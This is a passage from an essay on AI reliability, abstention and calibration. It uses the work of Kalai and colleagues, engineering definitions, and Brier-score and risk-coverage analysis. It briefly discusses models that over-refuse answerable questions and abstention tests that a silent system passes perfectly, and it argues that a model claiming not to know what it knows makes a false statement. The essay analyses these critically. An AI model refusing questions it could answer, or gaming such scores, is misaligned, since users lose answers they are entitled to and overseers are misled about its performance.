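The conclusion that the system is reliable follows only if never asserting a falsehood is enough for reliability. The argument depends on what the system asserts rather than on its error rate, which is undefined for a silent system.

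Kalai and colleagues describe a less extreme system that also never hallucinates. It consists of a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It looks up the answer when asked for the chemical symbol for gold, calculates when given "3+8", and replies "I don't know" to anything outside its fixed list of questions and well-formed calculations. Kalai and colleagues use this program, which would be easy to build, to reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have learned to imitate text but have had no further training, and their proof that base models err depends on the models being calibrated. In the article that accompanies their paper, they conclude that hallucinations are avoidable because language models can abstain when uncertain.

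The example refutes the claim that every question-answering system must hallucinate. But the program's answers are true only because the people who compiled the database got them right, and a list that included heads of government would need updating after elections. The program also avoids the hard part of abstaining. It only has to check whether a question is on its list, whereas a language model has to judge whether an answer it could give is likely to be true.

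### When "I don't know" is false

The third premise is the weak one. Someone who answers "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Australia is making a claim about their own knowledge, not about Australia. That claim is false if they know that the capital is Canberra. A witness who tells a court "I don't know" to protect a friend has lied, even though the statement isn't about the crime.

Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as valid by definition. They observe that a model that always gives this response avoids errors, "assuming IDK is not an error". In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know", whatever information the responder has. One of their examples of valid text is "I don't know Zdan's birthday", which would be false if written by someone who knows the date, such as Zdan's mother. This simplification suits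 their purpose of explaining why models give wrong answers, but it can't establish that a model that always says "I don't know" is truthful, because it assumes that the response is never an error.

System B's unreleased guesses on the easy questions are right 90% of the time. If a correct answer from a source that good counts as knowledge, 45 of B's statements that it doesn't have the answer would be false, compared with 40 false statements from A. A standard that forbids all falsehoods forbids B's too, even though they are about B itself and A's are about the world. B's would also fit the definition of a hallucination, since each is a plausible false claim presented as true.

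A defender of B could answer that knowing requires certainty and 90% is too low, so B knows none of the answers and all its replies are true. But by that standard almost anyone could truthfully say "I don't know" about almost anything, including the capital of their own country, and a listener would learn nothing about whether the speaker could help.

Another defence is that "I don't know" only signals that no answer is coming. A script that prints it whatever the user types arguably asserts no more than a parrot would. On this reading the third premise is true, and it would be safer still to print "No answer", which describes only the output, or to leave a blank. But the reply then no longer carries information about what the system knows. People normally take "I don't know" to mean that they should ask someone else, and they would be misled if the system had the answer but its designers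 had instructed it not to give it.

Some systems can say "I don't know" truthfully. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and is asked a question in Māori. It can admit ignorance without assessing its confidence, which a model that knows a little Māori would have to do. But a real version of the spoof model Luna would still have many of the answers it said it didn't know, because turning down a confidence dial doesn't erase what a model has learned. Training a model to abstain could have a similar effect. If the training only hid the correct answers that the Trust-Align models in *DeclineCraft* stopped giving, some of those models' claims of ignorance were false.

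The program in the bar meets the standard in both directions, provided that its assumptions are correct. It answers only when the evidence settles the question, and it says "I don't know" only when the evidence doesn't. Two other programs could take its place, both of which always reply "I don't know". One has no record of earlier evenings and no list of possible assignments. The other has both, and after the first fight it has worked out that Ann and Cal together will not fight. When somebody asks about Ann and Cal, the first program's reply is true and the second's is false, yet both programs are reliable by Rivest and Sloan's definition.

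## The view that a reliable system must also answer

A program that replies "I don't know" to every question can meet Rivest and Sloan's definition of reliability, but not the engineering definition in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which is "continuity of correct service". Service is correct when the system does what it is for. Any departure from that is a failure, including "no service at all". By this definition, a bank's payment system that is down for a day has failed for that day, even though it makes no wrong payments.

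Engineers have terms other than reliability for what a silent machine can achieve. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings, and availability is readiness to give correct service. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks is safe, because the trains stop, but it isn't reliable if the wiring breaks often. If it broke once an hour and recovered within a second, it would be available more than 99.9% of the time, but nobody could count on it to work for a whole afternoon. Avižienis and colleagues point out that safety and availability can also conflict. A signal that turned red at the slightest irregularity would prevent more collisions but delay more trains.

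Silence isn't always safe, either. A fail-silent system stops producing output when it fails, while a fail-safe system's failures do only minor harm. An autopilot that shuts off during a landing is fail-silent but not fail-safe. The harm from a chatbot's silence likewise depends on what people do without an answer. A parent who wants to know whether a berry is poisonous loses time, which can be more serious than the point a quiz player loses.

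The engineers' taxonomy also separates failures that come with a warning from failures that don't. In the invented example, System A answers all 100 questions and gives 40 wrong answers without warning. People who get "I don't know" at least know to look elsewhere. But a warning can be a false alarm, signaling a loss of function that hasn't occurred. System B declines all 100 questions although its best guess would be right on 60 of them, so 60 of its replies resemble false alarms.

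### What the system is supposed to do

Whether a system has failed depends on what it is supposed to do. Goody-2, a satirical chatbot that declines every request, does what its makers intended, so by this definition its service is correct. Avižienis and colleagues allow that a system can meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification.

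The choice of specification can reverse the ranking of the invented systems. System D has the same guesses as A and B, but it answers only the 50 easy questions. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each system handles correctly under three specifications.

| What counts as correct service | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| A correct answer, or no answer | 60 | 100 | 95 |
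| A correct answer, or no answer when the best guess is wrong | 60 | 40 | 80 |

If only correct answers count, a missing answer scores no better than a wrong one, so A beats D even though A gives 40 wrong answers and D gives five. If every abstention counts as correct, B gets full marks. Under the specification in the bottom row, D gains credit for withholding 35 wrong guesses and loses credit for withholding 15 correct ones. Declining also sensibly counts as correct when a question has no answer, since every guess would be wrong.

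The view that a reliable system must answer is most plausible in this last form. It requires a system to answer whenever it has a correct answer, but not to answer everything. However, users can't check whether a system meets this requirement, because they never see the guesses it withholds.

### Gaining truth and avoiding error

James, in *The Will To Believe* (1897), reaches a similar position in his reply to Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James argues that this rule merges two aims, knowing the truth and avoiding error, and that a person can achieve either without the other. Someone who rejects one falsehood may believe a different one, or may end up believing nothing, not even the truth. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

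James argues that evidence can't settle how to weigh gaining truth against avoiding error, so a person who would rather have no belief than a false one is expressing a fear of being fooled. He doesn't claim that gaining truth always matters more, but his argument challenges the assumption that zero falsehoods is a neutral standard and that any other standard needs a special defence.

He also accepts that it is often wise to suspend judgement until the evidence arrives, as with most scientific questions, where nothing important depends on deciding now. He defends believing ahead of the evidence only when a choice is live (both options seem possible to the person), forced (there is no way to avoid choosing) and momentous (a lot is at stake). In his example, a man who puts off proposing to a woman until he is sure she would prove an angel loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

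A chatbot rarely faces such a choice, but its users may, as the ambulance crew did at the fork. James claims "the right to choose my own form of risk". People can exercise that right only if they know roughly what the risk is, and System A's answers never include that information.

Goldman originally judged a source of beliefs by its ratio of true beliefs to false ones, which doesn't measure how many truths the source provides. Someone who formed one belief a year and was always right would have a perfect ratio. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman therefore adds power, roughly the capacity to answer many questions, as a separate virtue. Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, welcomes the addition of power and speed. On this account, a source that seldom answers but is nearly always right is reliable but has little power, though an engineer would call it unreliable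 if its job was to answer.

Hatfield, however, doubts that a basic mental process produces true and false beliefs in a fixed ratio. For example, checking a new belief against what one already remembers leads towards the truth if most of the stored beliefs are true, and away from it if most are false. Power also varies with the questions, as System A's error rate does.

### Coverage, risk and the curve that joins them

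Suppose a system faces N questions, answers n of them and gets w wrong. Its coverage c and selective risk r are

c = n/N and r = w/n.

Its accuracy over all the questions is c(1 − r), and its hallucination rate is cr if every wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

A silent system's selective risk, w/n, is 0/0, which is undefined because any number multiplied by 0 gives 0. Its hallucination rate is w/N, where N counts all the questions, including those it didn't answer, so the rate is 0.

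If a system gives a confidence figure with every guess, its operator can set the coverage by moving the threshold for release. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage. The table gives points on the curves of three systems with the same 60 correct guesses and 40 wrong ones. System C is equally confident in every guess, so its operator can only choose among them at random. System D releases its easy answers before its hard ones. The perfect selector is an imaginary system that releases every correct guess before any wrong one.

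| Coverage | Risk for C | Risk for D | Risk for the perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 75% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The area under the curve, ∫ r(c) dc from 0 to 1, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. It is 0.40 for C, about 0.19 for D and about 0.09 for the perfect selector. The area is above 0 even for the perfect selector, because at high coverage the system has to release some of its wrong guesses. System B has no point on the graph because its risk is undefined.

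The area gives equal weight to every level of coverage, which may not suit a particular user. For someone who needs answers to 90% of their questions, D is only slightly better than C, with a risk of about 37% compared with C's 40%.

### Why coverage must match

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses two hypothetical models to illustrate the problem of comparing systems. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% right. On 10,000 questions, the results would be:

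| Model | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 5% | 500 | 495 | 5 | 4.95% | 0.05% |
| Answers 80% | 8,000 | 7,200 | 800 | 72% | 8% |

The model that answers less often has a hallucination rate 160 times lower, but the other model's accuracy is more than 14 times higher. Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold. An abstention counts the same as a wrong answer in accuracy and the same as a right answer in hallucination rate. Some researchers subtract the hallucination rate from accuracy, which scores an abstention halfway between a right and a wrong answer.

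A system can change any of these scores by abstaining more or less often, even if it gets no better at choosing which questions to answer. If an operator suppressed a random half of System A's answers, the hallucination rate would fall from 40% to about 20%. The selective risk would stay at about 40%, because the remaining answers would be no more accurate.

Selective risk alone doesn't settle the comparison either. It is 1% for one model and 10% for the other, but the second figure covers 16 times as many answers and probably includes harder questions. A fair test would use the second model's 500 most confident answers. About 50 of them would be wrong if its confidence carried no information, but fewer than five might be if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. The published totals are compatible with both results, so settling the comparison would require measuring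 the second model's risk at 5% coverage.

The test may not work in the other direction. A model trained to abstain may offer no answers to the questions it declines, so moving a threshold cannot raise its coverage to 80%, and it provides only one point on the graph. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* therefore adjusts the other system's threshold until both have the same coverage, then compares their risks at that coverage.

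Even then, lower risk may come from better answers instead of better choices about when to abstain. D starts with 40 wrong guesses and withholds 50 guesses, 35 of them wrong, which leaves five errors among 50 answers, a risk of 10%. A more knowledgeable system might start with 20 wrong guesses and also withhold 50, 15 of them wrong, which leaves the same risk. Yet 70% of D's abstentions prevented an error, compared with 30% of the other system's. A researcher needs to know what each system would have answered to find out which one abstains better.

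### A test that silence passes perfectly

Some tests leave out coverage by design. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* takes 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, and gives them to three older OpenAI models with no supporting text. Any response except an abstention counts as a hallucination, even if it is true, so a system that always abstained would get a perfect score.

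Without an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking, all three models answered every question and scored 0%. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 62%. A separate filter that blocked poorly supported answers scored between 98% and 100%.

The test does have a legitimate use when a company allows an assistant to answer only from documents the company supplies, because even a true answer from the model's memory breaks that rule. The paper describes the test as a measure of whether abstention is enforced and does not claim that it measures factual accuracy.

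Part of the filter's high score follows from its formula. It calculates a support deficit,

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. A measures agreement among three attempts at the question, P measures how similar the answer remains when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. Each lies between 0 and 1. When there is no text, C is 0, so an answer gets through only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The filter is therefore stricter whenever there is no document, however much the model knows.

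A smaller test in the same paper has 50 questions, of which ten have an answer in the supplied text and 40 call for abstention. A script that printed "ABSTAIN" for every question would score 80%. Without the instruction or the filter, the models scored 50%, 62% and 70%, all below the script. Combining the instruction and the filter raised their scores to between 96% and 98%, and each model got nine of the ten answerable questions right. The models' lead over the script comes entirely from those ten questions, because the script gets full marks on the other 40.

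Wen and colleagues report that training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it should answer, and this happened with the Trust-Align models. A model that refused too often would still score well on a test in which every question calls for abstention.

### Avoiding invalid output can cost breadth

Programs that generate text can face a similar conflict between avoiding invalid output and having breadth, which means being able to produce everything valid. For some tasks, no program can be sure of achieving both.

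Suppose a program learns to print valid ticket numbers from examples. Either every positive whole number is valid or exactly one isn't, and the program isn't told which. It sees valid numbers one at a time, in any order, and every valid number turns up eventually. After each example, it can revise the set of numbers it would print. It succeeds if, from some point on, that set contains all the valid numbers and no others.

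An opponent who controls the order can defeat any fixed procedure:

1. The opponent shows 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program is prepared to print every number. This must happen eventually, or the program fails in the case where every number is valid.
2. By then the program has seen only finitely many numbers. The opponent picks one it hasn't seen, say 58, and skips it while showing the others. The program must eventually exclude 58, or it fails in the case where 58 is invalid.
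3. When the program excludes 58, the opponent shows it after all, waits until the program again accepts every number, and then skips another.

If this continues forever, every number appears, so all of them are valid. But the program keeps excluding valid numbers and never settles on the right set.

The task is easy without the demand for breadth. The program can print only the numbers it has seen and those larger than any it has seen. Once it has seen an example larger than the invalid number, if there is one, it makes no more errors. But a program that has seen only 1, 2 and 1,000 won't print anything from 3 to 999.

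This proof relies on the strong assumptions that there are infinitely many possibilities, that the program receives only valid examples, and that its set must eventually be exactly right. If the program also received the invalid number, marked as invalid, it could accept every number until that one appeared and then exclude it. A user might also tolerate an incomplete set, since at any moment the cautious program omits only finitely many valid numbers.

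Breadth also differs from coverage. A system that answers questions usually needs only one correct answer to each, not all of them, so the ticket example doesn't prove that such a system must decline some questions to avoid errors. The bar example is closer to that case, because the program had to say "I don't know" until all the assignments still consistent with the evidence gave the same answer.

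### How much of the dispute is about a word

Someone who thinks reliability means never asserting a falsehood can reply that there is good reason to distinguish "reliable" from "useful". A friend who seldom gives advice but is always right is a reliable adviser, and anyone who wants more advice can ask someone else. Rivest and Sloan made usefulness a separate requirement, and Goldman separated power from reliability. If "reliable" covered both, a buyer told that a product is "95% reliable" might also not know whether it answers the other 5% of questions wrongly or not at all.

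But ordinary usage also supports the engineers. People call a witness reliable for telling the truth and a bus reliable for turning up. Nobody would call a bus that never runs reliable because it is never late. Whether people call a source reliable depends on what they are counting on it to do, which may be to avoid misleading them or to give them an answer.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "reliable". One side calls the model that answers 5% of questions, and gets 99% of those answers right, reliable but weak. The other calls it unreliable. Given the same figures, both sides can agree on how often it will answer, how often it will be wrong and who should use it.

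Calling the silent system reliable, however, can suggest a prediction that its record doesn't support. Someone who has never driven has never crashed a car, but that doesn't show they would drive safely. Likewise, a system that has never answered has given no evidence of how often its answers would be right. Even someone who uses "reliable" only to mean that what a source asserts is true has no reason to trust the system's first answer.

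The choice of a target for developers also isn't just a matter of wording. If a company rewards its engineers only for reducing false statements, they can succeed by making the system answer fewer questions, whether or not the company calls the result reliable. The company also needs a coverage requirement or a penalty for withholding correct answers. Neither definition of "reliable" determines how large that penalty should be.

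## The view that knowing one's limits is enough

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells his judges how he tried to understand an oracle's statement that nobody was wiser than he was. He questioned politicians and poets with a reputation for wisdom and found that they thought they knew things they didn't. The craftsmen did know their trades, but because of this they also thought they were experts on more important matters. Socrates concludes that his only advantage is that he doesn't think he knows what he doesn't know. He would rather stay as he is, without the craftsmen's knowledge or their false confidence, than have both.

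His preference suggests a standard under which a source may answer any number of questions and often be wrong, as long as it accurately reports how likely each answer is to be right. The argument for this standard is that a source that reports its confidence accurately misleads nobody, because listeners can decide for themselves what to do with an answer that has a 30% chance of being right. If it rains after a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster never said it would stay dry. System C meets the standard because it answers all 100 questions, adds "60% sure" each time, and gets 60 right. System A makes the same guesses as flat assertions, so it fails the standard if a listener takes an assertion to mean 100% sure.

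### Measuring calibration

The formal version of this standard is calibration, in the strict sense used in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long series of forecasts, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Plotting these frequencies against the forecast probabilities gives the forecaster's calibration curve, which is the diagonal if the forecaster is well calibrated. Dawid notes that this property is also called "reliability". A calibrated forecaster is therefore reliable by definition in this sense, but the definition doesn't settle whether people should rely on one.

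The usual measure of error is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal. If a system states confidence c_k for n_k of its N answers, and a fraction a_k of those answers is right, its expected calibration error is

Σ (n_k/N) |a_k − c_k|.

Researchers generally group similar confidence figures, such as those from 60% to 70%, because few systems repeat an exact figure often enough to test it. The error is 0 for System C and for System D, which reports 90% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones. It is 40 percentage points for System A and would be 60 points for a system that made the same guesses but reported 0% confidence in each.

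A weaker check compares only average confidence with overall accuracy. Suppose a fault swapped D's labels, so that it reported 30% on easy questions and 90% on hard ones. Its average confidence would still match its accuracy of 60%, even though every label would be off by 60 points.

Dawid also proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who sees each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each evening that the next day's high is equally likely to be above or below. If the high was above that figure on 80% of days for years, an observer would conclude that the figures were too low. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, however, each day was an independent coin toss, so the run was an extraordinary coincidence and no reason to change anything. Dawid considers this certainty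 a problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster would be so sure. The theorem also means that a system can't show that it knows its limits by consulting its own probabilities, so somebody has to compare its answers with the facts.

### Taking the figures at face value

A recent theorem makes precise the claim that calibrated probabilities mislead nobody. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) consider someone who makes a long series of decisions, each time doing whatever would be best if the forecast were correct. This person's regret is how much more they could have gained by consistently treating each stated probability as a different one, for instance every "70%" as 40%. Foster and Hart prove that this regret equals the forecaster's calibration error, measured by the person's own gains and losses. Calibrated forecasts therefore leave users with no regret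 in the long run, whatever their stakes, provided those stakes are bounded. Conversely, a forecaster who never leaves such users with regret must be calibrated.

Suppose the error penalty is 3 points, so that an answer is worth using only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A user who takes A's assertions as certain will use all 100 answers and score −60, when ignoring them would have scored 0. C's user sees "60%" every time, ignores every answer and scores 0, which is the best score anyone could expect from relying on that label. C therefore has a real advantage over A, at least for people who act on the stated figures. Whether people do so is an empirical question.

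D's user, however, scores 30 by using only the answers marked 90%. C's user has no regret because regret compares only different ways of responding to the same labels. Users don't lose by trusting calibrated labels, but they may not gain anything either.

Confidence that is accurate overall can still mislead people. Like A's published error rate, C's "60% sure" is accurate for the whole set of 100 questions but wrong for someone who asks only hard ones. Dawid's theorem suggests a stricter test, where an examiner can check calibration on any group of days chosen in advance, such as days after rain. A forecaster who always announces the long-run rate of rain passes the ordinary test but fails this one if rain tends to come in spells. C fails it on the hard questions, while D passes on both the easy and the hard ones. Passing the stricter test requires some discrimination, which ordinary calibration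 does not, but only between the groups that the examiner thinks to check.

### What the squared error adds

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that rewards both calibration and discrimination. For each guess i, let c_i be the stated confidence, and let a_i be 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference,

B = (1/N) Σ (c_i − a_i)²,

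and lower is better. A system minimises its expected score by stating the true probability, so exaggeration and false modesty both cost points.

A gets a penalty of 1 point for each of its 40 wrong guesses at 100% confidence and none for its right ones, an average of 0.40. C's penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 for each of its 60 right guesses and 0.6² = 0.36 for each of its 40 wrong ones, an average of 0.24. D withholds its guesses on the hard questions but still reports 30% confidence in them, so the score can cover all 100 questions. Its average penalty is 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.21 on the hard ones, or 0.15 overall. A system that assigned 0% confidence to the same guesses would get a penalty of 1 point for each of the 60 correct ones, an average of 0.60.

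The score splits into parts that show where these differences come from. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, give a version with two parts, which they trace to work by Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1972. One part is the calibration error, this time squared. The other is the variance among answers that share a label, which is low if nearly all of them are right or nearly all are wrong. That variance is in turn the variance of all the outcomes minus the variance between the labelled groups, which gives the three-part form known as Murphy's decomposition:

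B = Σ (n_k/N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

Here ā is the overall share of correct guesses, 60% in the example. The terms are the calibration error, the resolution and the base uncertainty, which depends only on ā.

| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 100% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| C, always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
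| D, 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| D with its labels swapped | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Always 0% | 0.36 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

System C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. System D scores better than C by exactly D's resolution. System B has no row because it states no confidence, so its calibration can't be tested. The system that gives every guess 0% confidence scores worst.

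A badly calibrated forecaster can even be better than a perfectly calibrated one. In an example from Foster and Hart's 2023 paper, it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated and scores 0.25. One who announces 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry day is off by 25 percentage points every time but gets a better score, 0.0625. Anyone who kept a record for a few weeks would learn to read this forecaster's 75% as certain rain, but keeping a record wouldn't make the constant 50% any more informative. Likewise, a user with enough feedback could correct D's swapped labels and recover D. Correcting A's 100% labels in the same way would only turn A into C.

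Socrates's choice can also lead to a worse score. Suppose a craftsman is certain of his answer to every yes-or-no question, and that he is always right about his trade but right only half the time about justice. Someone who claims no knowledge and gives each answer a 50% chance will score 0.25 on any set of questions. The craftsman scores 0 on his trade and 0.5 on justice, so the two tie if the questions are evenly split. If more than half the questions are about his trade, the craftsman does better despite his false confidence about justice.

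### Calibration without knowledge

The constant forecaster needs to know how often it rains to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) prove in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing this or assuming that the weather follows any pattern. They describe forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who controls the weather and tries to make the forecasts fail.

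If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can cause rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

The forecaster can escape by choosing partly at random, provided that the opponent must choose the weather before learning which forecast was drawn. In an example from Hart (2015), the forecast is 25% or 60%, each with probability one half. One simple method uses only the forecaster's own record. Suppose it has rained on 36 of the 100 days with a forecast of 30%, six too many, and on 37 of the 100 days with a forecast of 40%, three too few. The forecaster now draws between these two figures, with odds of two to one in favour of 40% because its gap is half as large. Rain worsens the record for 30% if that figure is drawn, and improves the record for 40% if that one is. Dry weather has the opposite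 effects. With these odds, the expected harm and benefit largely cancel whether or not it rains.

The forecaster can always find either a figure with no gap or a neighbouring pair like this one. It can't rain too seldom on days with a forecast of 0% or too often on days with a forecast of 100%, so if every figure has a gap, "too often" must change to "too seldom" somewhere between them. Over a long enough series, each figure comes to match its record, apart from a small error that depends on how closely the permitted figures are spaced.

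A forecaster who uses this method may know nothing about the weather. A good calibration record therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, including the limits of their own knowledge. In their 2023 paper, Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, though they still regard calibration as useful. This method can't drive the Brier score to zero. If rain were as random as a coin toss, no forecaster could get below 0.25 in the long run.

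They also show that a forecaster doesn't have to give up expertise to become calibrated. One method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration error, whatever the weather and whoever the forecaster. The person keeping the record needn't understand the weather, and the original forecaster needn't know about the correction. An operator could therefore calibrate a system this way, but couldn't add resolution that the system lacks.

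These methods depend on learning the outcome after every forecast. A chatbot that gives someone a wrong date may never be corrected, so its makers can't count on calibrating it this way while people are using it. They would have to calibrate it on questions with known answers and hope that users' questions are similar.

### As sharp as calibration allows

A defender of the view can concede all this and ask for more than calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasts should be as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while remaining calibrated. A sharp forecast gives a narrow range for a temperature, or a probability close to 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no question.

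They illustrate the need for the rule with four simulated forecasters, who could, for example, be predicting temperatures. Each day's conditions determine an expected temperature, and the actual temperature varies around it. The ideal forecaster knows the conditions and announces the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores them and announces the long-run distribution every day. The third forecaster mixes the correct forecast with one that is a degree too high or too low. The fourth assigns each day's forecast to one of three students, all of whom make systematic mistakes.

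A standard calibration check records where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution. A tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. Over 10,000 simulated days, all four forecasters passed. The ideal forecaster's central 90% range is about 3.3 degrees wide and the climatological forecaster's is about 4.7. Both ranges contain the actual temperature 90% of the time, but the narrower one is more useful to someone deciding whether to protect a crop from frost.

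Calibration comes before sharpness. System A is always 100% confident, so it is as sharp as a system can be, but it is poorly calibrated. Among the calibrated systems, D is sharper than C and has the lower Brier score. A system that gave 100% confidence to its 60 correct guesses and 0% to its 40 wrong ones would be sharper still and have a Brier score of 0.

Gneiting and colleagues take the standpoint of a user choosing among competing forecasters, for whom only actual performance matters, whatever information each forecaster had. By this standard D is better than C, even if C is as sharp as calibration allows for a system that can't tell easy questions from hard ones. But the rule only ranks systems. It doesn't set how sharp a system must be before anyone should rely on it.

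It also leaves open which kind of calibration to require. Gneiting and colleagues define three and show that a forecaster can have any combination of them. One of their example forecasters reverses every signal, predicting cold when conditions point to warmth. It fails the check that the other four passed, but it is calibrated in the other two senses. One of these requires only that the forecasts contain the right overall mix of warm and cold, which a forecaster can achieve while being wrong about individual days.

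### Why a model that matches its training text makes errors

A language model can likewise match the overall mix of real text and still make false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this is sometimes unavoidable. Their theorem applies to base models, which have only learned to imitate text, and concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. In their example, a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes whole sentences like this one will produce mostly false ones, because few plausible sentences of this kind are true.

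Suppose that 20% of the facts in new text don't appear in the training text. A model that only repeated facts from its training text would make no errors. But it would give those facts a total probability of 100%, when they make up just 80% of the facts in new text. This 20-point gap is miscalibration in the theorem's sense. To remove it, the model must give about 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

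The facts missing from a training text can't be counted, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share by using the share of facts that appear exactly once. A fact that appears only once could easily have been left out, so many such facts suggest that many others were. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

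Kalai and colleagues later derived the result from a more general one, which also covers prompts and replies of "I don't know". They compare writing valid text with the task of judging whether a text is valid. Half the texts in the judging task are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge if it accepts a text whenever it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's own error rate when it generates text is then at least

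2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ, the measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their share of real text.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the judging task. If it rejects valid texts, calibration requires it to give the rejected texts as much total probability as they have in real text. Each rejected text gets at most 1/|E|, and too few of them are valid to account for that total, so most of it goes to errors.

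The bound is nearly exact for an unknown birthday. A model that has never seen the date gives each of the 365 possibilities a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date because 1/365 is below it. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the judging task, a misjudgement rate of 50%. There is no miscalibration, because the model accepts nothing. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

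For many arbitrary facts at once, Kalai and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that, with probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain a fact found nowhere else in the training data, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20% and δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with a million. They also prove that a model can be calibrated and still keep its error rate close to s.

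The result leaves many hallucinations unexplained. It does fit the case of country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. Capitals appear so often in training text that s is close to 0, so the formula doesn't guarantee any errors. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model represents the information poorly. The original theorem also needs assumptions about how facts are distributed. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of them, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the amount of training text, until the bound no longer guarantees any hallucinations.

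### Two things a model can be calibrated about

The theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate is compatible with the idea that accurate confidence protects people from being misled, because the two concern different probabilities. In the theorem, calibration means that a model produces statements about as often as they occur in real text. On the view that began with Socrates, it means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Kalai and Vempala make this distinction when they reprint OpenAI's calibration graphs for GPT-4, which come from a multiple-choice test, and note that the graphs don't show the kind of calibration in the theorem.

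The model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is calibrated in both senses, since each date is right for about one person in 365. The program hallucinates when it picks a date and prints it as a plain statement, because the reader doesn't see the probability. It would not hallucinate if it printed "1 in 365" beside the date, or printed "I don't know" instead. The model's probabilities would be the same as before, and just as accurate.

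However, replacing dates with "I don't know" changes how often the program produces each kind of text. Suppose 80% of real replies to questions about birthdays give a date and the other 20% are "I don't know." A system that always replies "I don't know" gives that reply a probability of 100%, so its δ is 80 points. This large δ is why the theorem does not constrain a system that never answers. Such a system is very poorly calibrated over texts, and its calibration about answers is undefined because it gives none.

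Kalai and colleagues accept the consequence in their 2026 paper, writing that models trained not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated". They mean that a good assistant should guess less often than a faithful imitation of its training text would, not that it should misstate its confidence. Their 2025 paper proposes a test of whether a model acts on accurate confidence, which they call behavioural calibration. An examiner can check whether the model abstains when it should by comparing its accuracy and error rates at several stated confidence thresholds, without asking it for a percentage.

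## The view that the right standard depends on what errors and silence cost

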